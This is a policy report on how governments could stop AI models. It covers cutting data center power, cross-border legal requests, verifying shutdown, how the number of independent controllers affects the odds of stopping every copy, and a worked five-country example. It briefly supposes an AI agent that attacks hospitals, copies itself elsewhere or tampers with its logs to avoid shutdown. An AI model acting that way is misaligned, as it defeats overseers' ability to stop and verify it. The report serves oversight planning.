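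States have started to acquire better equipment for disconnecting large customers, though it is meant for power shortages. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires new sites of 75 megawatts or more to have technology that lets grid operators curtail their power use during a severe shortage. From June 2027, PJM plans to cut off data centers of 50 megawatts or larger when electricity runs short, usually with 30 minutes' to a few days' notice, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. A legislature that wanted a faster power cut could use the same switches, and would mainly need to add a second legal ground for using them.

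Under new reliability rules, officials may at least learn whom to call. PJM explains that data centers are not yet subject to the mandatory standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but FERC has told NERC to submit a first set by December 31, 2026. NERC's draft would require the owner and operator of any site of 50 megawatts or more with a high-voltage connection to register, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The register would not list the models at each site, and it would leave out smaller sites that could also run a model.

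### What happens when a data center loses the grid

Data centers can switch to backup power when their grid supply is disturbed, as has happened several times in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a faulty part on a transmission line there caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. Data centers using about 1,500 megawatts left the grid. NERC's *Incident Review* found that utility equipment had disconnected none of them, and that their own protective systems had switched them to backup power.

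When a data center switches to backup power, batteries instantly supply the computers until diesel generators start, although some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. Many data centers also switch to backup power if they detect three disturbances within a minute, and they stay on it until staff reconnect them to the grid. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the Virginia grid for hours that night.

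A similar event followed in February 2025. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, later asked what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts left the grid at once, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). An event of that size happened on July 22, 2026, when a power line in Virginia failed at 7:56 am and data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group to switch. In all, about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup, then returned to the grid within half an hour.

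A deliberate power cut would trigger the same equipment. Operators often store a day or two of diesel on site and have contracts for more, so officials would also have to stop the generators or the fuel deliveries. For that they would need the cooperation of the building's operator, whose refusal or absence was presumably why they cut the power.

The events in Virginia also show a risk of sudden disconnection. When a large customer abruptly stops drawing power, power stations briefly produce too much electricity, and voltage and frequency rise. PJM kept the grid stable in July, but its engineers worry about larger events. A government that wants to cut off several gigawatt-scale sites should warn the grid operator first, even if it warns nobody else.

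Some future data centers will not need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centers, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, that are planned to generate power on site. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026), which also relies on Cleanview, reports that by October developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centers. Developers will probably not build all of these. To cut power to those they do build, officials would have to close a gas valve or shut down a private power station, and a utility might have no role.

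### Asking another country for help

Suppose the firm with the fine-tuned model is Swedish and its servers are in Sweden. The American developer has no control over the servers, and American agents cannot enter the building that houses them. The formal way to ask Sweden for help is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its courts and police to help with a criminal case.

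Asking another country for legal assistance is normally far too slow a way to shut down a model. A panel appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests from abroad. A year later, a Council of Europe committee reported that requests typically took six to 24 months among countries that had joined the Council's cybercrime convention. Officials in the requesting country check and translate the request, officials in the receiving country check it again, and a local prosecutor may then have to take it to a judge.

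Besides being slow, the system exists mainly to collect evidence. Swedish police could stop the model by seizing the servers as part of an investigation, but they would need grounds under Swedish law, and many countries refuse to carry out a seizure unless the conduct is a crime in both countries. A request to stop a model because it *might* become dangerous would be unlikely to succeed.

The cybercrime convention, signed in Budapest in 2001, also requires each member to keep a contact point available day and night. An American official could use it to have Swedish authorities preserve data on the firm's servers, but this would leave the model running. A protocol opened for signature in 2022 adds a faster procedure for mutual assistance in criminal matters when there is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, but it too creates no general power to shut down a service.

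The quickest lawful approach may be to give the host country the facts and let it use its own powers. If an AI agent running in a data center in Narvik were attacking American hospitals, the US government could show Norway its evidence, and the Norwegian cabinet could decide whether the attack threatened Norway's security interests without processing a formal request for assistance. The US might have to share classified evidence to convince the ministers. Officials could also telephone the data center's operator and ask it to suspend the customer under its terms of service.

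Police in different countries have acted simultaneously, but usually after a long investigation. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out to other criminals. German investigators had been working on the case since 2018. Countries that expect to need a model stopped in an afternoon would have to agree beforehand on contacts, standards of evidence and legal grounds.

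### Checking that the model has stopped

Within minutes of a shutdown, anyone with an account can test whether the model still responds in each region, much as Classmethod did when Fable 5 returned. If every region returns an error, the public has probably lost access, but the developer's engineers or a licensee with a private copy could still be using the model.

Investigators can learn more from cloud records, usually within hours. A host keeps records of requests, bills and chip activity, which should show the model's use falling to zero at a particular time. These records are more convincing when the host and the developer are separate companies, because investigators can compare two sets. If Anthropic reported that it had stopped a model at 6 pm and Amazon's records showed the same servers working hard at 9 pm, investigators would need an explanation. But a host's records cover only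 its own machines, and records of chip activity may not show which model the chips were running. If the AI system may have tampered with its logs, as in Colgan and colleagues' example, investigators need measurements from equipment it could not access.

A sworn statement can cover every copy a company knows about, including those on machines that no outsider has identified. A court should ask for one from the developer and another from each host, each signed by someone who personally checked. Since a company can restart a paused model in minutes, one statement on the day of the shutdown proves little about the following week. The court could require a new one every few days, along with immediate notice of any restart.

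On-site inspectors can see whether particular machines are off, and can seal them, but they can't easily recognize a model by looking at running servers. Power meters and satellite images of the cooling equipment can help confirm that a whole site has shut down, but not that one copy of a model has. The two eight-chip servers needed for a trillion-weight model draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, which is one five-thousandth of the consumption of a 100-megawatt data center, so ordinary changes in other customers' use would hide the drop. Inspecting a site abroad also requires the host country's consent, because no treaty gives foreign officials a general right to enter data centers to check on AI models.

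Some proposals would build checks into the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of the server. A slower response doesn't prove the chip is farther away, since network congestion could also have caused the delay.

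To check whether a chip is running a forbidden model, inspectors would need a record of its work as well as its location. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could later use to check how a company had trained a model. A similar record could help show whether a chip had run a particular model after a shutdown order, although fine-tuned versions would again complicate the comparison. Companies would object that these records could expose their weights and customers' data, and older chips would lack the feature. Nvidia's recent chips can already produce a signed report that confirms they are genuine and identifies their firmware. These reports are useful evidence when a machine's owner agrees to the check, but inspectors can't use them to detect machines they don't know exist.

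## Keeping a model running versus being able to stop it

A developer that keeps copies of a model in several buildings can lose one building without interrupting its service. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers, which showed companies in the Gulf why distant copies are useful. But extra copies also give a government more to reach when it orders a shutdown.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

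On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from firefighting caused more damage.

AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which have separate power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others should take over its work. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, but the design allows for the loss of only one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The zones in a region are far enough apart to protect against a fire, but they are all within 100 kilometers of each other, so an attack on the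 whole area can disable more than one.

The ride-hailing company Careem, two payments firms and three large banks reported disruptions. The National (2026) reported that one of the banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, took 48 hours to restore its mobile banking, although the bank did not say what caused the failure. Internet Policy Review also links the strikes to halted airport operations and a closed stock market, but the war could have caused both without any damage to a data center.

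AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* asked whether the extra distance would slow services down. The delay would matter little for a chatbot, which often takes several seconds to finish an answer. Frankfurt is about 5,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a signal needs at least 50 milliseconds for the round trip.

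The law was a bigger obstacle to moving. Gulf countries usually make banks keep customer data in the country. The UAE's central bank temporarily allowed banks to move some data abroad, but no other Gulf state had loosened its rules by March 10, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, points out that a company that obeyed such rules by keeping its backups in the same region might lose them along with the original data. If it moved its data abroad in the emergency, it might break the law.

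Noon Post reported that drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 23. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline, but that most customers had resumed work in other regions.

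According to Fortune (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, which uses Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. But an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that government work at the IL4 and IL5 security levels stays in US facilities, so the drones may have missed every copy of Claude that the military uses. No frontier model is publicly known to have gone offline because of the strikes.

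### What customers and governments concluded

Many of the affected companies had no business in the Middle East and had not known that their cloud provider was routing work through it. Abuwasel reports that financial analysts expect companies to start paying for service in several regions. Cloud providers also have reason to spread their work across regions, because they may have to refund customers after an attack. In 2017, Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that had canceled a charter flight when the war in Yemen closed Saudi airspace. The courts reasoned that anyone who signs a contract during a regional war should expect military disruption.

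The UAE was already splitting its planned AI campus into smaller sites and is also considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the campus by mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). EnterpriseAM describes a proposal for Gulf states to write contracts that let critical systems move to allied countries within minutes. Interest in data embassies has also grown.

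Moving a system abroad also puts it under the jurisdiction of the host country's courts. If a bank moves its servers from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt, they are safer from drones, but a German judge could order them shut down.

### When a model stops without warning

The harm from a sudden stop depends on what the model was doing and whether anyone can take over. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check 300 prescriptions a night for dangerous combinations, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to check one by hand. If the model stops at midnight, the hospital needs 15 hours of pharmacists' time before morning. It could delay the less urgent prescriptions, but some patients would get their medicine late and others might get it unchecked.

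If a model were shut down, a bank that uses it to screen payments for fraud would have to choose between approving payments unscreened and blocking them. A power company that uses a model only to forecast demand could go back to an older forecasting program. Abruptly stopping a model that operates equipment directly could leave a task half finished.

Officials can reduce this harm by giving users notice, or by letting the model finish its current tasks but blocking new ones. Either would be reasonable if the problem were a weak safeguard that nobody had yet exploited. If an agent were already attacking other hospitals, an hour's notice would give it another hour to do more damage or copy itself elsewhere.

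### The arithmetic of staying online and of stopping

Suppose each copy of a model works 99% of the time, each copy's failures are unrelated to the others', and any one copy can serve all the users. The service fails only when every copy is down. With three copies, the share of the time that at least one works is

1 − 0.01³ = 0.999999, or 99.9999%.

One copy would be down for about 88 hours a year. All three would be down together for only about 32 seconds.

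Now suppose a shutdown order has a 95% chance of reaching and stopping each copy, again independently. The order succeeds completely only if every copy stops:

- three copies: 0.95³ = 0.86, or 86%;
- ten copies: 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, or 60%.

On average, the order would stop nine and a half of the ten copies, but there would still be a 40% chance that at least one kept running. For a 95% chance of stopping all ten, the order would need a 99.5% chance of stopping each.

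Both results assume that failures are independent, which was not the case in the Gulf, where one attack disabled two zones. If a single event, such as a regional war, disables all three copies for 0.1% of the time, expected downtime rises from 32 seconds to almost nine hours a year.

A legal order can also stop every copy at once. The June restrictions took Fable 5 offline for 18 days, about as much downtime as a service with 99.9999% uptime would have in 49,000 years. Anthropic could not have shortened the suspension by adding servers.

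This helps the regulator. The table is based on ten copies of the model, and on each controller independently having a 95% chance of receiving the order and stopping all the copies it runs. If one company controls all ten copies and can stop them with one command, the order has a 95% chance of stopping them all, however many buildings they are in. That chance falls as the company shares control with others.

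| Independent controllers | Chance that all ten copies stop | Chance that at least one keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |

The number of organizations that independently control copies of a model therefore matters more than the number of buildings where the copies are kept. A model may be easier to stop if one developer holds copies in ten countries than if three unrelated companies each hold one copy in the same city.

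Some controllers are also much less likely to obey than others. Suppose two American companies each have a 95% chance of stopping their copies on an American order, and a third company, in a country hostile to the United States, has a 20% chance. The chance of stopping every copy is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20, or 18%. It cannot exceed 20%, however cooperative the other companies are.

Separate companies are not always independent. Two American cloud hosts waiting for the same court to rule on an order will probably both obey or both refuse, so the calculation should count them as something between one controller and two.

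A hospital that fears a wrongful order would want a working copy of the model to survive it. In the table, ten controllers give the hospital a 40% chance of still finding one, which is also the chance that a dangerous model escapes the order. No arrangement of copies can improve one of these chances without worsening the other. The hospital can avoid the conflict only if it has something other than that model to switch to.

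### The security case for few copies

Extra copies also help thieves, who need to steal only one. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the developer has about a 3% chance of losing the weights with three copies and about a 10% chance with ten. A shutdown order to the developer could not stop the thieves from running the stolen copy.

RAND, an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and described five levels of security in a 2024 report. Even at the second level, a developer should keep every copy on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also lists less secure copies among the ways to bypass a developer's main defenses.

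RAND's fifth security level is meant to withstand the most capable governments, and it puts security well ahead of availability. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. A hospital could hardly accept that rule for a system it relied on every night. However, RAND was studying theft and deliberately left out the protection of availability, so its advice does not determine how many copies of a model the hospital's supplier should run.

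Newer guidance is stricter about where the weights may go. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every system that directly uses the weights be kept in a "weight enclave", and that each enclave be in a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing data would make theft over the network very slow. At one megabit per second, for example, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy out, compared with 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link. Staff would have to move larger files on encrypted disks.

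The proposed standard allows more than one enclave, so it does not rule out a backup site. But it is mainly meant to protect models that developers use for their own research. A popular chatbot needs thousands of running copies, and its developer can realistically limit only how many systems and companies hold those copies.

RAND considered the fifth security level impossible to achieve in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies could use proven technology to build data centers that run models at this level. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In *After Mythos*, IAPS calls on the White House to speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

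Such sites would make a model's copies much easier to count. But the isolation that protects against theft would also make it harder for outside inspectors to check whether a model had stopped running.

### Choices for a developer or regulator

A developer could combine several of these options, and a regulator could require some of them.

| Choice | If a building is lost | If officials order a stop | Main weakness |
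|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies | Service may end | Officials have few copies to find | One accident or attack can stop the model |
| Many copies, one controller | Service continues | One command may stop every copy | The controller may refuse, or a government may misuse its power |
| Several parties must agree to a stop | No effect | Slower, but harder to abuse | One party may block an urgent order |
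| Registry of copies | Helps the operator find a spare | Officials miss fewer controllers | A leak would help thieves and attackers |
| Fallback to an older model | Basic service continues if the fallback is elsewhere | Users lose less | The older model may have the same fault |
| Agreement between states | Could reserve space in an allied country | Can reach foreign controllers | Governments must trust each other's evidence |

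For most commercial models, keeping many copies under one company's control is a sensible starting point. Users can keep using the model if a fire or drone strike disables a data center, and officials have a single company to contact if they want the model shut down. The weakness is that both running and stopping the model depend on that company and on the government with the most power over it.

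### Requiring several parties to agree

Developers already divide some control among their employees. Anthropic's security practices require more than one person to authorize access to the systems that develop and run its frontier models, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal a model. Requiring more than one official to approve a shutdown would make it harder for one of them to abuse that power, but it could also cause a fatal delay.

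Suppose three parties can vote to stop a model. When a stop is justified, each has a 95% chance of voting for it in time. Each party also has a 1% chance each year of voting for an unjustified stop.

| Votes needed | Chance that a justified stop goes ahead | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| All three | 86% | 0.0001% |

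Requiring two votes out of three gives up very little reliability and makes a wrongful stop about 100 times less likely than if any one party could act alone. This again assumes that the parties act independently. Three agencies whose heads all answer to the same president might vote together, so it would be better to choose, for example, a regulator, a judge and an independent testing body.

Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a caution from NIST, the US standards agency, that organizations should consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when public safety needs an immediate response. One solution would be to let any one of the three parties pause a model for a day, and require a second vote to extend the pause.

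A split encryption key, like the one suggested for sealed storage, could help enforce a pause. If unlocking the weights required any two of three key holders, a server could not load the model after a restart without their cooperation. Somebody would still have to shut down the servers already running it, and an attack on the key holders could leave hospitals without the model after an ordinary power failure.

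### A registry that lists controllers

A registry would help most when many companies run copies. If better records and tested contact details raised the chance of stopping each of ten independent companies' copies from 95% to 99%, the chance of stopping all ten would rise from about 60% to about 90%.

For each group of servers, the registry should therefore list the cloud host, the country, any fine-tuned versions and a person who can stop the servers at any hour.

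After the Gulf strikes, publishing a list of hosts' street addresses would be unwise. The regulator could hold names and contacts, and each host could keep its own addresses and disclose them when it received an order. That would take a few minutes longer but leave less for thieves and foreign militaries to steal. A registry would still miss stolen copies and any that companies chose to hide.

### Falling back to another model

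The best protection for a hospital is usually a second model that it has already tested. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its other models kept running. A customer who had prepared could have switched to one of them the same evening and kept the service running at somewhat lower quality.

A developer ordered by law to stop a model still has its chips, so it can shut that model down and load an older one onto the same servers within minutes. A drone strike may destroy the chips, in which case the older model has to run in another building.

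A fallback model is useful only if whatever stops the first model is unlikely to stop the fallback too. Mythos 5 would have been a poor substitute for Fable 5 because the two share the same underlying weights. An older Claude model would have worked in June, but not if the government had restricted every Anthropic model. A model from a different developer would have remained available even then. A European hospital worried about any American order would need a model that no American company controls, such as one with released weights running on the hospital's own servers.

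Suppose the hospital's main model has a 1% chance of being suddenly suspended in a given year, and an unrelated fallback has a 1% chance of being unavailable at that moment. The chance of losing both is 0.01%. If the fallback is a copy of the same model on another cloud, the chance of losing both may remain close to 1%.

Staff need regular practice with the fallback. Prompts that work on one model may produce worse answers on another, and staff may forget how to work without either model. A hospital could switch to the fallback for an hour each month, just as it tests its generators. Regulators could require these drills where a failure might kill people, which would make it easier for them to order a shutdown when necessary.

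### Abuse, dependence and agreements between states

A fallback does less to reassure a government that fears another country's power over its hospitals and banks. The June letter gave no specific details of Washington's national security concern, according to Anthropic, so foreign customers could not judge whether the order was justified. A future administration could use the same power to gain an advantage in a trade dispute.

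A sovereign cloud alone would not end this dependence, so such a government might want a complete copy of a model that it or a local company controls.

If many governments took that route, it would be harder to stop a model. If five governments had their own copies, each would control its copy independently, and some might refuse any order from the US government. A government that uses its control over a model in ordinary political disputes therefore gives others a reason to take that control away, and may then be unable to stop the model in a real emergency.

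An agreement between states could make separate copies of a model easier to stop. Each country would keep control of the servers in its territory but promise to pause a model under conditions all had accepted in advance. In the earlier example with one uncooperative company, raising its chance of obeying from 20% to 90% would raise the chance of stopping every copy from 18% to 81%.

No such agreement appears to exist for frontier models. A useful one would settle in advance whom to contact, what evidence is needed and which legal grounds apply. It would also list the incidents that justify a pause and require at least two governments to approve any pause longer than a day. It could also require the country requesting the pause to let its companies supply a safer model to hospitals and utilities in the meantime.

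Governments with very different politics might still agree on a narrow list of incidents, such as an AI agent attacking power grids in several countries. They would find it much harder to agree on a jailbreak like the one in June, which Anthropic and the US government assessed differently despite being in the same country.

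## A worked example: one model with copies in five places

This example uses an invented American developer, Wrenfield, and its invented closed model, Tern, which has a trillion weights. The laws and the treaty are real. Criminals have tricked Tern into helping them break into several hospitals' networks, and officials in several countries want Tern stopped.

Wrenfield keeps the master copy on its own servers in Virginia. An American cloud host runs copies in Ireland and sells access to customers in the EU and Britain. An Emirati company runs another copy in Abu Dhabi for customers in the UAE and the EU. Wrenfield can't log in to the Abu Dhabi servers, but the software there needs a new license key from Wrenfield every 30 days.

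Estonia has licensed a complete backup, which it keeps switched off on servers it owns in its Luxembourg data embassy. A Singaporean bank has fully fine-tuned Tern to answer customers and check payments, and runs the result on its own servers. A real developer would have many more copies, including some serving Americans.

### Filling in the table

| Copy | Holder | Who can switch it off | Holder's home state | Host state | Market states | Immunity |
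|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master copy, Virginia | Wrenfield | Nothing is running; Wrenfield can delete it | US | US | None | Absent |
| Serving copies, Ireland | Cloud host | Cloud host | US | Ireland | EU countries, UK | Absent |
| Serving copy, Abu Dhabi | Local operator | Operator at once; Wrenfield within 30 days, by withholding the key | UAE | UAE | UAE, EU countries | Absent |
| Backup, Luxembourg | Estonia | Nothing is running; Estonia can delete it | Estonia | Luxembourg | Estonia, if it starts the model | Clear |
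| Fine-tuned copy, Singapore | Bank | Bank | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Absent |

The table of powers assumes that the break-ins are serious enough to meet each law's conditions. "Clear" means a government has plain legal authority or holds the copy itself. "Arguable" means a law might support the order, and "absent" means no government has the power. A government not listed in a cell doesn't have that power.

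| Copy | Pause | Withdrawal | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | US: arguable | Absent; this copy serves nobody | US: arguable |
| Ireland | US, EU, Ireland: arguable | EU: clear. US, UK: arguable | US: arguable |
| Abu Dhabi | UAE: clear. US, EU: arguable | UAE: clear. US, EU: arguable | UAE: arguable |
| Luxembourg | Estonia: clear | EU: arguable | Estonia: clear |
| Singapore | Singapore: clear | Singapore: clear | Singapore: arguable |

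The United States appears in three rows but has no clear power in any of them, because no federal law plainly lets an official stop a model. Ireland's power to pause the servers on its soil is only arguable. Irish police would need a criminal case to seize them, and the cloud host has committed no crime. Luxembourg has no entry.

### Singapore's powers over the bank

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), regulates the bank. MAS can direct any financial institution on technology risks and "the safe and sound use of technology to deliver financial services", according to Legal Wires' *Financial Services and Markets Act 2022*. This power took effect in May 2024, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 Provisions on Technology and Risk Management*. MAS could use it to order the bank to stop running Tern altogether, or only to stop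 offering it to customers.

A bank that disobeys can face a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day it continues after conviction. Running Tern for 30 days after conviction would bring the fines to at most S$4 million. A large bank could afford that, but it would probably obey because it needs its license from MAS.

Under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, a minister can give orders to anyone, including companies that are not banks. The minister must be satisfied that the order is needed against a serious and imminent threat to an essential service or to an interest such as national security or public health. The *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2018) sets a maximum prison term of ten years for refusing. The order overrides contracts and other Singapore laws, and people who obey it in good faith are not liable, so the bank's customers could not successfully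 sue it in Singapore for obeying.

However, the measures must counter a threat to computers. Hacking into hospitals would qualify, but helping someone make a nerve agent would not. MAS's power over financial technology would also be a poor fit for the nerve agent case, so Singapore might have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

Deletion is harder to justify. After a serious incident, Singapore's cybersecurity commissioner can order remedial measures on computers the incident may have affected, and the Act's examples include removing malicious software. An official could argue that Tern was malicious software, but the bank could reply that the criminals had used somebody else's copy and that its own had harmed nobody.

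A proposed rule could also slow deletion. In June 2026, MAS proposed that financial institutions keep immutable and offline backups, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS proposes to amend Notices on Technology Risk Management* (2026). An immutable backup is one that nobody can change or erase for a set period. If the rule covered the bank's fine-tuned weights, the bank could switch Tern off in minutes but could not delete the last copy until that period ended.

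MAS issued guidelines on AI in October 2026. They take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that they make banks accountable for AI that other companies supply. Once the guidelines apply, the bank will find it hard to argue that a fault in Tern is only Wrenfield's responsibility. The guidelines do not create a power to stop a model.

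### Three orders

Each column below starts from the original situation and assumes that whoever receives the order obeys it.

| Copy | US export control letter to Wrenfield | EU withdrawal decision to Wrenfield | Emirati emergency order to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Stays on disk; foreign staff lose access | No change | No change |
| Ireland | Stops | Runs for British customers only | Keeps running |
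| Abu Dhabi | Runs until the key expires | Runs for Emirati customers; European sales depend on the operator | Stops |
| Luxembourg | Estonia can start it | Stays off; Wrenfield may ask for its return | No change |
| Singapore | Keeps running | Keeps running | Keeps running |

**The US letter.** Suppose the Commerce Department sends Wrenfield a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Like Anthropic, Wrenfield asks the cloud host to cut off everyone's access, and the Irish copies stop that evening. The host may have contracts with European hospitals, but no Irish or EU law requires it to keep Tern running.

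The letter does not bind the operator in Abu Dhabi. But Wrenfield would be unlikely to risk sending another key, so that copy would stop within 30 days. If Emirati hospitals depended on Tern, the UAE could order the operator to keep it running. The operator would then have to choose between its own government and American officials who could deny it more chips. It has the complete weights, so its engineers might be able to remove the key check.

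Estonia's ministries have been using the Irish service, so if the letter stops it, they will have a good reason to start their backup copy. Estonia already has the files, and running them in the same room would not be an export.

The bank can also keep running Tern but will get no more updates. Running a copy on its own servers is neither an export nor a transfer. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish a control on models meeting certain technical criteria. The bank and the Abu Dhabi operator might then need a license to send Tern to another country or company, but it is much less clear that they would need one to keep using it.

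**The EU decision.** A withdrawal decision would not stop any copy completely. Wrenfield would stop supplying Tern in the EU and ask the cloud host to do the same, but the Irish servers would still answer questions from Britain. The Abu Dhabi operator also has European customers, but the Commission's decision binds Wrenfield, not the operator. Wrenfield could threaten to withhold the next key unless the operator stopped serving those customers.

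The Commission might also ask Wrenfield to recall Estonia's backup, since Wrenfield supplied it to a government in the EU. The Luxembourg treaty would not exempt Estonia from EU law. Estonia's better argument is that the backup serves national security, which the AI Act leaves to member states. Estonia might have to choose between cooperating with the Commission and keeping its backup. Wrenfield would not face such a conflict, because no American law requires it to sell Tern in Europe.

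If the UAE government ordered a shutdown, the operator could stop the Abu Dhabi copy within minutes, cutting off its European customers as well as its Emirati ones. It might still owe those customers the service, although commercial contracts often excuse a company when its government forbids it to perform. The order would not require anyone outside the UAE to shut down their copies.

Wrenfield would care a great deal about how the Emirati government carried out the order. If the operator switches off the model, the files stay where they are, but if police seize the servers, the government may end up with a usable copy of Tern, especially if the operator helps unlock it. Wrenfield could then lose its most valuable secret through an order meant only to pause the model.

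### If Wrenfield were Chinese

Now suppose Wrenfield is Chinese and nothing else changes. A Chinese developer probably wouldn't keep its master copy in Virginia, but leaving it there shows the effect of nationality alone.

| Entry | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia: holder's home state | US | China |
| Virginia: pause and deletion | US: arguable | US, China: arguable |
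| Abu Dhabi: pause | UAE: clear. US, EU: arguable | UAE: clear. US, EU, China: arguable |

China's power to order a shutdown is arguable because its laws are less clear about servers abroad, though Wrenfield's managers would probably obey such an order. They could delete the files in Virginia remotely or withhold the key from Abu Dhabi, but they could not switch off the Irish copies because an American company runs them.

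The United States would have a stronger argument for pausing the Virginia copy, because its emergency economic powers cover foreign-owned property. But a letter to Wrenfield's headquarters would achieve much less. The US would have to deal directly with the cloud host to stop the Irish copies.

The November 2026 rule on chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies might help. It covers "significant" computing provided "to or for" those companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Wrenfield rented the Irish servers and used enough computing power, the rule would apply. But the cloud host runs Tern for its own customers, so it could argue that it is not providing computing to Wrenfield.

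The rule's purpose supports the cloud host. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop people from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A European who asks a Chinese model a question on an American company's servers is not obviously doing that. But Wrenfield earns money from those servers, so an official could say that the servers work "for" Wrenfield. The same uncertainty would affect the operator in Abu Dhabi.

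The entries for Luxembourg and Singapore stay the same. The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The bank might therefore need the US government's permission to buy more chips, whether Tern came from California or China.

### Mistakes the table exposes

If the developer is American, officials who wanted to stop or secure all five copies would need help from the United States, the UAE, Estonia and Singapore. They might not need help from Ireland or Luxembourg, even though copies are stored in both countries. Officials who assumed that the country where a copy is stored also controls it might waste the first hours contacting the Irish and Luxembourg governments.

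Wrenfield, the developer, also cannot shut the model down alone. It cannot immediately switch off any of the running copies. It can delete a master copy that nobody is using, ask the cloud host for help and wait for a key to expire.

The Luxembourg backup is the copy most likely to start once the Irish service stops, but officials might leave it off their list because it was switched off during the hospital break-ins. They should talk to Estonia before they issue the order, and perhaps offer its ministries a safer model.

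An "arguable" entry can also mislead people who read it as a prediction. The Commerce Department's authority over Fable 5 was doubtful in June, but Anthropic withdrew the model that night. The table covers what governments can lawfully order, but companies may obey an order long before a court decides whether it was lawful.

The entries can also change within minutes. If the bank copied its version of Tern to a branch in Frankfurt, the table would need a new row with Germany as the host state, and European regulators could gain powers over a version previously outside their reach.
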